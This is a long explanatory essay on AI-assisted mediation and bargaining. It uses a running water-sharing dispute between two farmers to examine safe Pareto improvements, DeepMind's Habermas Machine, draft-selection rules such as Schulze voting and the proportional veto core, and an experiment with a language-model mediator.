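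*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) proposes a mediator that sees every agent's intended move. Agents can let the mediator move for them, and it maximises their combined payoff while ensuring that none of them gets less than if nobody had delegated. In simulations this produced higher total payoffs than either the original games or a mediator that used punishment. But the guarantee that nobody ends up worse off is weak, because in a deadlock both farms get nothing. This mediator could therefore run Ana's favourite schedule every season and leave Ben with nothing.

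### Making failure cheaper

Another approach is to reduce the harm from a disagreement about fairness without trying to resolve it. A safe Pareto improvement is an agreed change to the way the parties bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off, however they would otherwise have bargained. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties who would otherwise fight a war over some territory. They could instead hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

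Suppose that Ana and Ben will go to court over the source if their talks fail, at a cost of 10 each. They could agree in advance to accept a quick mock judgment instead. Ana could still hold out for 70 and Ben for 40, and if the mock judge decides as a court would, neither has a weaker position than before. If they deadlock, they save the 20 they would have spent on court, without having to agree on what is fair.

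*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken, in which each of two players would like the other to swerve. The players get (−9, −9) if neither swerves and (3, 3) if both do. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. If each player confidently expects the other to swerve, neither will think that tossing a coin to decide who swerves is an improvement, even though it looks like a sensible compromise.

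Sauerberg and Oesterheld instead have the players commit to making certain payments and acting on the result of a symbolic version of the game, which they then play. The players can afford the payments because the original game includes an extra option that nobody would normally choose. Every payoff becomes half its old value plus 2.5, so −9 becomes −2, 1 becomes 3, 3 becomes 4, and 5 stays the same. The players' incentives to swerve or not are unchanged, and no result is worse for either of them. In randomly generated games, allowing payments made such improvements considerably more common, which gives a mediator another reason to question the ban on payments between the farms.

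People may still refuse a safe Pareto improvement, or bargain harder because of it. If a deadlock becomes cheaper, Ana might hold out for 80 instead of 70. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in April 2026 by the Center on Long-Term Risk, compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of people with insurance to take more risks. The agenda discusses two conditions that could reassure the other party:

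- **Participation independence.** An agent makes the same demands whether or not the other party takes part in the improvement.
- **Foreknowledge independence.** An agent makes the demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other party would not take part.

An agent meets only the first condition if it always demands 60% but would have demanded only 50% had it expected the other party to refuse. DiGiovanni leaves open whether the second condition is necessary. The parties might also want different improvements, and would then have a new bargaining problem.

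DiGiovanni and colleagues have a partial answer for computer programs that can read each other's code. In their example, two AI assistants have to schedule a meeting for the people they represent. The first slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. Both sides get nothing if the assistants don't agree, which can happen when each insists on its own side's favourite. But if both programs also offer to take the third slot after a clash, each side gets at least 1. The offer doesn't reward stubbornness, because a side that gave in would also have got 1.

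Under certain assumptions about what the players believe, they prove that no player loses by being willing to fall back at least this far. In general, the guarantee is the least that each player could get from any efficient outcome. For the farms, that is zero for both players, because the frontier runs from (0, 50) to (100, 0). But if Ana and Ben first agree to consider only outcomes between (40, 40) and (70, 20), the guarantee becomes (40, 20) again. This time it would apply only after a deadlock, and they could still bargain for something better. Ana could lower Ben's guarantee by exaggerating what she thinks is fair, but she couldn't raise her own.

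There is less evidence about language models. DiGiovanni plans to test whether they make hasty commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements, first in conversations and then in negotiations between AI agents. DiGiovanni's agenda describes current models as mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even with plenty of background material, but this was an informal impression from early 2026, and newer models may do better.

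### When the mediator hears both sides in private

An AI mediator that interviews Ana and Ben separately can learn both farmers' standards before either knows the other's. But people who think the mediator will act on their answers have a reason to slant them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld note that players in Chicken may claim to expect the result they want, whatever they believe. In Gächter and Riedl's experiment, the students' private views of a fair split were more moderate than their offers, but nobody used those views to set the split. People might be less candid with a mediator that used their views this way.

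Keeping the lists of acceptable standards private stops Ben from reading Ana's and shortening his own to take advantage of it. But if he guesses that she is flexible, he can still list equal gains as his only standard. The mediator could require each of them to list at least two standards, though Ben might then add one that he knows Ana will reject.

The mediator can also substitute for programs' ability to read each other's code. Each farmer could give it a sealed demand, along with any fallback they would accept after a deadlock. The mediator would open both submissions together and announce a fallback only if both farmers had named the same one. Ana would have to commit to her demand before learning whether Ben had offered a fallback, so her demand could depend on her guess about his choice but not on the choice itself. This would meet the condition of participation independence but not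 necessarily the stricter one.

A mediator that knows both standards can also tell when a protective rule is wasting water. Under Armstrong's rule, it would know that (55, 30) is better for both farmers than (40, 20), but telling them can bring back the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose the mediator always uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule to divide any remaining gains. If Ana is honest, the farms move from (40, 20) to (55, 30). If she falsely claims to believe in the largest total, they move from (40, 0) to (70, 20), so she gets 15 more by lying. But if the mediator says nothing, it withholds an agreement that both farmers would want.

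For Ana and Ben, the mediator should probably speak up. They are settling one dispute, and an early interview with the roles reversed may reveal an exaggeration while doing much less harm than leaving water unused. But an insurer that brings a thousand claims to the same AI mediator, or a chatbot that tries many versions of a case on it, can learn which principle gets the best result. Penalties are easier to justify in those cases, because a mediator that gives in to an exaggerated claim once will probably face it again.

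## Drafting a shared statement with language models

Ana and Ben need a text they can both sign as well as a set of numbers, and a language model can draft one in seconds. The best-known system for this is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to find common ground among people who disagree about public policy. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) developed and tested it with 5,734 people in the UK. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, they list contract agreement and conflict resolution among its possible uses, although nobody in their experiments had a claim against anyone else.

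The system was named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate, without his approval. *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025) reports that he objected in a newspaper article that the researchers had misunderstood his theory. DeepMind replied that it had no intention of using his name for any future project or service, though researchers still use it for this system.

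### From private opinions to a group statement

Suppose five people discuss whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure has eight steps:

1. Each person spends five minutes privately writing an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model reads all five opinions and writes 16 candidate statements on the group's behalf.
3. A second model, the personalised reward model, reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the 16 candidates.
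4. The system treats the predicted rankings as ballots and holds a simulated election. It repeats steps 2 to 4 to get several winning drafts.
5. The five people see these drafts and rank them, and a real election selects the group's first statement.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of that statement.
7. The system writes and selects new drafts using the opinions, the first statement and the critiques. The group ranks these too.
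8. Each person chooses between the first statement and the winning revision.

Each question takes about 15 minutes, and the participants never talk to one another. Human mediators call a private meeting with one party a caucus, so Tessler and colleagues describe their system as a caucus mediator.

Both elections give each person one equal vote and use a ranked-choice rule called the Schulze method, which keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. Other rules can pick a different draft from the same ballots. A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), reports that the simulated election, which chooses between drafts, did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people strongly endorsed.

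*habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes one session about compulsory voting. The winning first statement mainly opposed it but suggested that the government find ways to raise turnout without coercion, an idea none of the five people had proposed. By the end, four opposed fining people who don't vote, and the fifth still disagreed.

### How the two models learned

Both models began as versions of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind language model. The researchers trained them further on data from 2,473 people, who had discussed 1,630 questions in 578 groups.

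The writing model has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Participants rated the quality of its statements, and the researchers trained it to imitate the ones that scored well. According to the LessWrong explainer, they did this three times with new participants and kept only statements with an average rating above 5 out of 7.

The reward model is much smaller, with 1.4 billion parameters. It reads the question, one person's opinion and one draft, and gives the draft a score. The researchers broke each participant's ranking into pairs, such as "this person preferred draft A to draft B", and fitted the scores to those pairs with a standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model. If the drafts score r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

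1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If two drafts have equal scores, the model predicts that each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring draft's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the model until the drafts that people preferred tend to score higher.

"Personalised" means only that the model has read a paragraph by the person whose ranking it predicts. It knows nothing else about them. If Ana's opinion says she wants a fair schedule and leaves out that she could never accept less than 50, the model has no way to take this into account. (It may also predict some people's preferences less accurately than others', which matters for detecting bias.)

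Tessler and colleagues also tried a much larger general-purpose model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, without training it for the task. It predicted rankings better than chance but worse than the small reward model. Newer models might well do better, but the small model had the advantage of being trained on rankings from people doing this exact task. A developer trying to predict which settlements disputants will accept would need similar data from people with a stake in the outcome.

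### What the 2024 experiments found

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The human mediators were trained to write group statements and received a bonus for each one their group preferred, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the system's statement 56% of the time. They also endorsed its statements more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for their greater length (about 126 words, compared with 105 for the human mediators' statements).

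A separate panel of 155 people rated the system's statements as clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Tessler and colleagues also claim higher ratings for perceived fairness in their summary, but the detailed results give weaker support for this. The panel thought the system's statements were less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion, but its ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the group's opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

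The critiques seem to have helped. Across three sets of groups totalling 1,692 people, participants chose the revised statement over the first one 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether people were just favouring what they had worked on, the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the system produced some of the later drafts without using them. Participants preferred the drafts that used the critiques.

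Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured this by subtracting the smaller side's percentage from the larger side's, so a three-to-two split scores 20 and a four-to-one split scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points. One person changing sides can move a group of five by 40 points, so the rise is equivalent to roughly one person changing sides in every five discussions. Participants reported that their view did not change in 60% of rounds and that it moved toward the group's opinion in 30%.

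In a comparison experiment, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without mediation, and their groups did not become less divided, so exposure to other views was not enough. But in an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the system's, so the benefit may come from this form of mediation and not from AI in particular.

Tessler and colleagues also estimated how much weight the statements gave to each side. They converted every text into numbers that represent its meaning, and measured where it fell between a plain yes and a plain no. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight that was also 0.29. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. A plausible explanation is that the first statement leaned toward the majority, people in the minority objected,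 and the revision took their objections into account.

Opinions tended to move the other way, with the majority growing in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. So a minority could gain influence over the text while losing members. That may be a good result in a discussion of the voting age, but a farmer would want to know whether he was gaining supporters or only influence over the text.

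The researchers then held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, over three weekly sessions. Agreement within groups rose as before, and on five of nine questions, separate groups tended to move in the same direction. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for example, rose from 60% to 75%, but views on Brexit did not change.

### What its designers concede

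In the follow-up paper, Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the system assumes people state their views sincerely, and that repeated use might teach some of them how to manipulate it. They doubt that any model will predict preferences perfectly. They also warn that simply adding more people and optimising for endorsement might produce short, bland statements. One remedy they suggest is to split 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, find common ground at each table, and then combine the results in stages.

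They intend the system's statements as proposals for people to revise, approve or reject, not as binding policies. They leave open whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real. This question matters a great deal for mediation, which people usually seek because they have something at stake.

There is still little evidence from outside the laboratory. Palomo Hernández (2025) noted in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that DeepMind had not released the system to the public and that only its designers had tested it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues point to early evidence that a similar tool can improve community notes, the corrections that users write for misleading posts on X. This is encouraging, but people who write a note on someone else's post don't have to divide anything among themselves.

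### Is agreement the right goal?

Palomo Hernández's main criticism is that the designers made agreement the system's goal. A discussion can usefully end with people discovering that their positions are irreconcilable, but that would be a failure by the system's standard. Habermas, on this reading, thought people should be open to agreement when they argue but didn't have to reach it.

Tessler and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They wrote that a group statement need not express a single view, and that people may endorse one because it fairly records a "settled disagreement". The follow-up paper describes how such a statement could say that the group agrees on one thing but disagrees on another. The eight steps allow this. But the researchers trained the system to win endorsement, so an honest record of a deadlock has to compete with drafts that sound more hopeful. The experiments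 measured how much people liked the statements, not whether the system can recognise a deadlock.

Palomo Hernández also objects that participants never argue with each other, so any change of mind comes from an algorithm's guess about what they will accept. This seems too strong, because the statements contain other people's reasons and participants can object to them in writing. Still, nobody has to answer anyone else. If Ana tells a machine why equal sacrifice is fair, and Ben reads only a sentence he can accept, he may never face her argument.

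In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a "generator of consensus" produces and whether it is morally inclusive. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, interprets the argument to mean that people lose some autonomy when they can't contest how a system represents them. The critique stage partly addresses this problem, and Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest going further by showing people their own predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes.

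Zaghouani proposes that every draft include a line naming the conflicts of values that remain, and that participants be able to trace each clause to the contributions behind it and challenge it. This design is still untested, but the line about remaining conflicts would take almost no effort to add. It would have made the compulsory voting statement more accurate, since one of the five people never agreed with the statement.

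A different worry is that people like the statements because they think a machine is objective. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argued in a May 2025 letter to *Science* that participants may have trusted the system because they misunderstood it, according to MINT Lab's summary, *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*. The system's designers chose its ranking method and tuned its models, and could have chosen differently. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements, but they may not have known about these choices.

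The convergence that followed successful human statements counts somewhat against this explanation, because a belief that machines are objective can't have caused it. Some people also distrust algorithms, which would have lowered the system's ratings. The direct test would be to show people identical statements, labelled as written by either a person or an AI. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra calls for research of this kind and thinks people who see AI as neutral may examine its statements less critically. The choice of procedure can decide the farm dispute, so it would be a serious problem if Ana accepted a procedure because a computer had chosen it.

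Sætra also asks whether the system helps people resolve their differences or only finds a "linguistic compromise" that leaves the underlying tensions in place. Some people in the experiments did change their positions, so the effect can't be only a matter of wording. But the question is more pressing when two people are dividing something.

### A statement that allocates no water

Suppose Ana and Ben each write an opinion, and the system returns this statement:

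> Both farms should benefit from the new water, neither should sacrifice more than its fair share, and the schedule should treat the two families as equals.

Ana and Ben can both endorse the shared statement without reservation. Ana thinks a fair share of the sacrifice is an equal one, which means (70, 20). Ben thinks treating the families as equals means equal gains, or (40, 40), and he doesn't count the water Ana misses out on as a sacrifice.

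On the Pareto frontier, the statement clearly rules out only (0, 50) and (100, 0), where one farm gets nothing. Every point in between fits some reasonable reading of it. An engineer opening the valves would not know which schedule to run, and both farms stay at their disagreement point of (0, 0) until somebody decides.

Critiques might not fix this. Ana could ask for more emphasis on what each farm gives up, and Ben for more on what each farm gains. A revised statement could promise to "take full account of both". Both would probably prefer it to the first version, as most participants in the experiments preferred the revised statements, but it still wouldn't settle how much water each farm gets.

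Suppose another draft offers the (55, 30) compromise, with Ana's favourite schedule in three of the next twelve seasons and the (40, 40) schedule in the other nine. Both farmers would have to accept less than they think is fair under this draft but would concede nothing under the vague one, so both may rank the vague draft higher. With only two voters, a draft wins a head-to-head contest when both prefer it, so the vague draft would then defeat the workable compromise.

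The mediator could require every draft to name a schedule. That would solve the problem of vagueness, but the rankings might no longer show what people really think. Five strangers ranking statements about the voting age have little reason to misrepresent their views, while Ana has a good reason to rank (55, 30) last if she thinks this will get her a better draft. A settlement between two farmers also needs both of them to agree, whereas a statement can win in a group of five even if one person rejects it. The finding that revisions gave extra weight to minorities is therefore very weak evidence about the farmers' case.

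The way of working carries over better than the measure of success. Ana and Ben could still write privately, read a draft, criticise it and see a revision. They could also use the system to record exactly where they stand:

> We agree on the three schedules and on what each is worth to each farm. We agree that no water should go to waste. Ana believes that both farms should give up the same amount from their best schedule. Ben believes that both farms should gain the same amount. We have not agreed on a schedule.

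This doesn't allocate any water either, but nobody could mistake it for a settlement. It also saves them from arguing again about the figures, and gives each of them a description of the other's view that the other has approved.

### Words, principles and terms

Ana and Ben can endorse the same words without agreeing on a principle, and they can agree on a schedule without agreeing on why it is fair. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this sort of partial agreement in a 1995 article, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*. In one version, people accept an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires. For example, they can write "equality" into a constitution while holding different views about particular laws. The vague statement about the water is this kind of agreement.

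Sunstein was more interested in the reverse case, in which people agree on a result and perhaps a modest reason for it, but not on a general theory. Judges with opposed philosophies can often decide a case together this way. He advises people who are stuck on an abstraction to try something more particular. For Ana and Ben, that means leaving aside whether gains or losses should be equal and asking whether both could accept three seasons in twelve.

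The political philosopher John Rawls looked for agreement at a more general level. In an overlapping consensus, people with different religious and moral outlooks support the same conception of political justice, each for reasons from their own outlook. Rawls was thinking about the basic institutions of a whole society, so the comparison with two farms is loose. But Ana and Ben could do something similar with the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which Ana might support for its equal percentage sacrifices and Ben for its equal percentage gains.

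A mediator can tell these situations apart by asking Ana and Ben separately what they think the draft awards, and then changing the facts. Suppose that when the agreement runs out, a neighbour offers Ana the fallback worth 20 from the earlier example. Each cell in the table shows Ana's and Ben's gains.

| What they share | Award they expect now | Award they would expect after the neighbour's offer |
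|---|---|---|
| The vague statement | Ana: 70, 20; Ben: 40, 40 | Ana: 73, 18; Ben: 52, 32 |
| The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule | Both: 57.1, 28.6 | Both: 63.4, 24.4 |
| Three seasons in twelve | Both: 55, 30 | Ana: 73, 18; Ben: 52, 32 |

Parties who agree only on the wording of a statement already expect different awards. If they also agree on the terms but not on a principle, they expect the same award now but will disagree again when the facts change. A shared principle prevents both disagreements, which makes it more valuable and harder to reach.

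Rawls similarly distinguished an overlapping consensus from a modus vivendi, an arrangement that each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. A schedule without a shared principle need not be so fragile. Ana may keep to three seasons in twelve because she gave her word, even if the neighbour's offer would let her demand more. But her promise gives neither of them guidance on what to do after the twelve seasons end.

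Habermas, the philosopher the system is named after, regards compromise as legitimate when interests conflict and the bargaining is fair. In *Between Facts and Norms*, he distinguishes a compromise, which each side may accept for its own reasons, from a consensus, in which the same reasons convince everyone. An AI mediator that helped Ana and Ben settle on the terms (55, 30) would have done something useful, as long as it didn't tell them that they now agreed about fairness.

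Vague words can also get into an otherwise precise agreement. Suppose the contract sets out all twelve seasons and then adds that the farms will "adjust the schedule fairly in a dry year". If a drought halves what every schedule is worth, Ana will expect (35, 10) under that clause and Ben will expect (20, 20). Before they sign, the mediator should ask each of them to apply the clause to a drought with actual figures. If their answers differ, it could suggest keeping the same mix of seasons in dry years, which would give them (27.5, 15).

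## Rules for choosing which draft wins

A language model can write more drafts than Ana and Ben would read, so a system that shows them only one needs a rule for picking it. The rule determines how far one person's approval can make up for another's dislike, so a developer who chooses it is answering a question of fairness, even if they treat it as a technical setting.

### Adding up approval

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built a predecessor of the Habermas Machine. It wrote 16 drafts, predicted how strongly each group member would agree with each one, and combined the predictions into a single score per draft:

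W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

Here u₁ to uₙ are the n members' predicted agreement with the draft, and α sets how much extra weight goes to the least satisfied. When α is 0, W is the plain average. As α grows, W approaches the lowest score in the group. The formula is undefined when α is exactly 1, so the system then ranks drafts by the product of the scores.

Suppose Ana's and Ben's agreement scores for a draft equal their gains from it in thousands of euros, and the drafts cover every schedule on the Pareto frontier. The winning draft then depends on α.

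| α | Winning schedule (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 100, 0 |
| 0.32 | 70, 20 |
| 1 (product) | 50, 33.3 |
| 2 | 44.9, 36.7 |
| Unlimited (lowest score) | 40, 40 |

Changing one number in the formula moves the result along the whole stretch of the frontier that Ana and Ben are arguing about. Ranking drafts by their average score is the largest-total rule, ranking them by the product of the scores is Nash's rule, and ranking them by the lowest score gives Ben's answer. A value of 0.32 happens to give Ana's answer, but two other farms would need a different value because her rule depends on each farm's best case, which the formula leaves out.

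Bakker and colleagues asked people to rate drafts that the system had picked to maximize the average, the product or the lowest of the group members' scores. No method reliably did better than the others, even on the measure it was meant to maximize. The one clear difference was that drafts picked by the average pleased the least satisfied member more than drafts picked to please that member.

Bakker and colleagues suspect that drafts with a high average already suited the dissenters. That is plausible for questions such as whether to lower speed limits, where a well-worded paragraph can please everybody. Even when group members started on different sides, at least one draft won everyone's agreement in 41% of rounds. But on the farms, giving Ana another season on her favourite schedule means taking something from Ben, so the null result probably wouldn't hold there.

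### Counting rankings instead

The Habermas Machine uses rankings to choose the winning draft. In their follow-up paper, Tessler and colleagues explain that adding up scores assumes we can compare how strongly different people feel, and that people might gain by exaggerating how much they like or dislike a draft. With rankings, Ana can put a draft last, but she can't indicate how much she dislikes it.

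*The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) describes the voting rule that the system uses. For each pair of drafts, the method counts how many people prefer each one. Majorities can run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so the method also compares chains of drafts. A chain is as strong as its weakest link. A beats C overall if the strongest chain from A to C is stronger than the strongest chain from C to A. The winner is a draft that no other draft beats overall. By October 2026, more than 200 organisations were using the method.

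Schulze's method does very little for two people. Suppose neither of them ranks any drafts equally. For each pair of drafts, they either prefer the same one or split one to one. If they split over A and B, A could beat B only through a chain of drafts in which both people prefer each draft to the next. But then both would prefer A to B, so they wouldn't have split. The same reasoning applies to B, so neither draft beats the other. The method removes any draft that both people rank below some other draft and leaves the rest tied.

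Suppose there are six drafts that each set how many of the next ten seasons the farms will use Ana's favourite schedule. The farms use the (40, 40) schedule in the remaining seasons.

| Seasons on Ana's favourite | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's gain | 40 | 46 | 52 | 58 | 64 | 70 |
| Ben's gain | 40 | 36 | 32 | 28 | 24 | 20 |

Within this range, Ana prefers more seasons and Ben prefers fewer, whether they judge by principle or by interest. They disagree about which draft is better in every pair, so all six drafts tie, including Ben's own answer and Ana's.

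The tie-break then decides the dispute. According to *Fast Schulze Voting Using Quickselect* (2024), Schulze suggests drawing a ballot at random and following its order. For the farmers, this would give (70, 20) and (40, 40) an equal chance of winning and the four compromises no chance. The same paper suggests making small random changes to the strength of the links instead, which treats all candidates equally, so each of the six drafts would have a one in six chance. But if the model had written more drafts that favoured Ana, one of those drafts would be more likely to win.

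DeepMind's experiments would rarely have run into this problem, because most groups had five members, who can't split evenly over a pair of drafts.

### Giving each side a veto

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object to Schulze's method in larger groups too, because it lets even a slight majority override everyone else. Minorities influenced the statements in DeepMind's experiments, but only on average, and Chooi and colleagues want a guarantee for every group. They propose the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981.

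The idea is that a group of voters can block a draft if they all prefer enough of the other drafts to it. A smaller group needs a larger set of preferred drafts: 30% of the voters need more than 70% of the drafts, and half the voters need more than half. The core is whatever no group can block. In symbols, a group T out of n voters blocks a draft if everyone in T prefers every draft in some set S to it, and

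share of all drafts that are in S > 1 − |T|/n + ε.

The allowance ε is zero in the strict version, and a larger ε makes blocking harder. A draft's critical ε is the smallest ε at which nobody can block the draft. It measures how far the draft falls short of being common ground.

Ana is half of the voters in her dispute, so she can block a draft if she prefers at least four of the six to it. She can therefore block her two worst drafts, which have no seasons and one season on her favourite schedule. Ben can block the drafts with four and five seasons on that schedule. Together they could block a draft only if both preferred the same alternative, which never happens here. The drafts with two and three seasons remain, at (52, 32) and (58, 28), on either side of the (55, 30) compromise that averaging produced.

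To choose between those two, the farmers could take turns striking out the worst remaining draft until only one is left. Whoever starts makes three of the five vetoes. Going first is therefore worth 6,000 euros to Ana or 4,000 to Ben, so they might toss a coin to decide who starts.

### Searching an endless supply of drafts

Nobody can rank everything a language model might write. Chooi and colleagues prove that a mediator can get close to the core by sampling:

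1. Draw a large number of drafts from the model.
2. Pick a voter at random and ask which of the remaining drafts they like least.
3. Remove that draft, and repeat from step 2 until one is left.

The number of drafts needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε² and doesn't depend on the number of voters. For an ε of 0.1 and a 95% chance of success, the formula requires about 10,800 drafts and almost as many questions. Provably, no method can do much better in the worst case. About 30 random drafts would be enough to include a suitable one with the same probability, but it is hard to tell which one is suitable.

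Choosing the worst of several thousand drafts is hard, so the mediator can instead ask voters to compare two drafts at a time, though this takes many more questions. Picking voters at random works better for a town than for two farmers. With the six drafts above, there is a three in eight chance that one farmer gets at least four of the five vetoes, which puts the result outside the core. The farmers can avoid this by taking turns.

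Chooi and colleagues compared selection methods on a simulated population. They had a language model play 100 personas, write a statement on a political topic for each, and rank all 100 statements on each persona's behalf. They then gave the methods data on only 20 of the personas and 20 of the statements. On abortion, a veto method closely related to the one above chose statements with an average critical ε of 0.0008 (lower is better), compared with 0.0108 for Schulze's method. Choosing the statement with the most first places averaged 0.0865, which was worse than choosing at random.

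Unsurprisingly, the method designed to find the core came closest to it, and Schulze's 0.0108 is small in absolute terms. The tests of language models seem more informative. Chooi and colleagues also asked a model to write a common-ground statement, first for the mixed population and then for conservative personas only. These are the average critical ε values for abortion.

| Method | Mixed voters | Conservative voters |
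|---|---|---|
| Veto method | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Model told only the topic | 0.010 | 0.278 |
| Model given the 20 statements | 0.006 | 0.231 |
| Model given the statements and rankings | 0.003 | 0.198 |
| Model given descriptions of the 20 voters | 0.003 | 0.107 |
| Random statement | 0.061 | 0.175 |

The model did well for a broad population but badly for a politically one-sided one. When it knew only the topic, it did worse for conservatives than picking one of their own statements at random. Real conservatives may differ from a language model's portrayal of them, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But two people in a dispute can easily be as unusual as that group, so a mediator should ask them to rank drafts before relying on a model's prediction of what they have in common.

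### Who fills the pool

The core lets each side block a share of the drafts, so the result depends on which drafts are included. Suppose the model keeps returning to Ana's answer and adds several slightly reworded copies of the five-season draft.

| Near-copies added | Drafts each farmer can block | Seasons in the drafts that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 6 | 2 or 3 |
| 2 | 3 of 8 | 3 or 4 |
| 4 | 4 of 10 | 4 or 5 |
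| 6 | 5 of 12 | 5 |

Ben has to use his vetoes on the copies, while Ana can use hers on the compromises. Neither has changed their mind, but adding six redundant drafts has moved the result from around (55, 30) to (70, 20).

Schulze's method resists distortion from duplicate drafts. The explainer *habermas machine* lists this and resistance to strategic voting among DeepMind's reasons for choosing it. If a random ballot breaks the tie, Ana's chance of winning stays at one half no matter how many copies the model adds.

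Chooi and colleagues deliberately let how common a statement is among the drafts affect whether it can win. They imagine a model that writes 99 neutral summaries and one statement that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral summaries as interchangeable, Schulze's method elects the insult whenever a slight majority prefers it. Under the veto core, the minority can block the insult because it is so rare among the drafts.

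That is a good argument when the frequency of a view in the pool is evidence about the group. In a dispute between two people, it may reflect only the model's tendencies. If the model wrote nothing but Ana's draft and Ben's, and wrote hers 51% of the time, she could block his and he couldn't block hers, so he would lose 20,000 euros because of a two-point difference in how often the model wrote each draft. Chooi and colleagues use almost the same case as a step in proving how many drafts a method has to sample.

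They accept that the source of the drafts must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest, among other options, picking a voter at random and having the model write from that person's perspective. For the farms, that could produce three drafts that copy Ana's position and three that copy Ben's. Each farmer would block two of the other's drafts, leaving one from each side and no compromise. The pool needs drafts between the two positions as well as equal numbers from each side. Tessler and colleagues say that the Habermas Machine had no special mechanism for producing a representative set of drafts and only excluded exact duplicates, so near-copies could remain.

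Evenly spaced drafts, like the original six, solve the problem of copies. But when two parties want opposite things, the core is the middle of the pool, so the result still depends on where the list starts and ends, as it did with the multimatum. The mediator should therefore show Ana and Ben the whole list, let them remove near-copies, and get them to agree on both ends before anyone votes.

### Several statements instead of one

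Generative social choice, a framework that Fish and others developed, returns several statements rather than a single winner. As Chooi and colleagues describe it, the statements together represent the group. A minority can then have a statement of its own, and no statement has to suit everybody. Drafting is harder than in the veto method, which only needs random samples, because the system must find statements that maximise some function of the voters' preferences.

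For Ana and Ben, a set of two statements would probably have one for equal sacrifice and one for equal gains. This could be a useful start to a mediation, since each farmer would see their own view stated properly next to the other's. But the farms can run only one schedule at a time, and the two statements wouldn't determine which.

### Rankings and the size of gains

The veto core depends only on how each farmer ranks the drafts, while the bargaining solutions also use the size of each farmer's gains and losses. Suppose each extra season on Ana's favourite schedule reduced the draft's value to Ben by 1 instead of 4, so that the five-season draft was worth (70, 35). Both farmers would rank the six drafts as before, and the core would still contain the drafts with two and three seasons. But of the six, Nash's rule would now choose the five-season draft instead of the two-season one.

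If a rule ignores the size of gains, Ana can't improve her result by exaggerating her harvest, and nobody has to decide whether a thousand euros matters as much to her as to Ben. But if three more seasons would bring Ana 18,000 euros and cost Ben only 3,000, that seems relevant to what is fair, and Ana could reasonably complain about a rule that ignores it.

The core also doesn't account for what happens if the talks fail. If Ben had a fallback offer worth 30, he would refuse the three-season draft, which gives him only 28, even though it is in the core. The mediator would have to remove every draft that left him worse off than his fallback. Three drafts would remain, and only (46, 36) would be in the core, so Ben's fallback would help him much as it does in bargaining.

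Ana and Ben have already agreed on what each schedule is worth, so a bargaining solution uses that information better than voting does when they divide the water. Voting on drafts seems better for the parts of the contract that nobody can put a value on, such as who inspects the channel or how the text describes the principle each of them still holds.

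## What experiments show about language models mediating live disputes

A mediator also has to run a conversation in which people get angry, misread each other and sometimes walk out. Only a few experiments have had a language model mediate a live dispute. The most informative is the jersey experiment that Hale and Gratch published in September 2026. Their AI mediator was good at calming people and suggesting trades, but it did not clearly produce more settlements. The dispute was mostly about facts and interests, so the experiment is only weak evidence about people like Ana and Ben.

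### The jersey experiment

Hale and Gratch recruited 164 people in the United States to play the seller. The language model GPT-4o played the buyer, who wanted a refund for a basketball jersey. They could bargain over the refund, the negative review each had posted about the other, and apologies. Each seller divided 100 points among these issues to show how much each mattered to them, and could earn a bonus of up to $3 for getting what they had said they wanted. After eight messages, either side could make a final offer or walk away, and the seller got no bonus if either side walked away.

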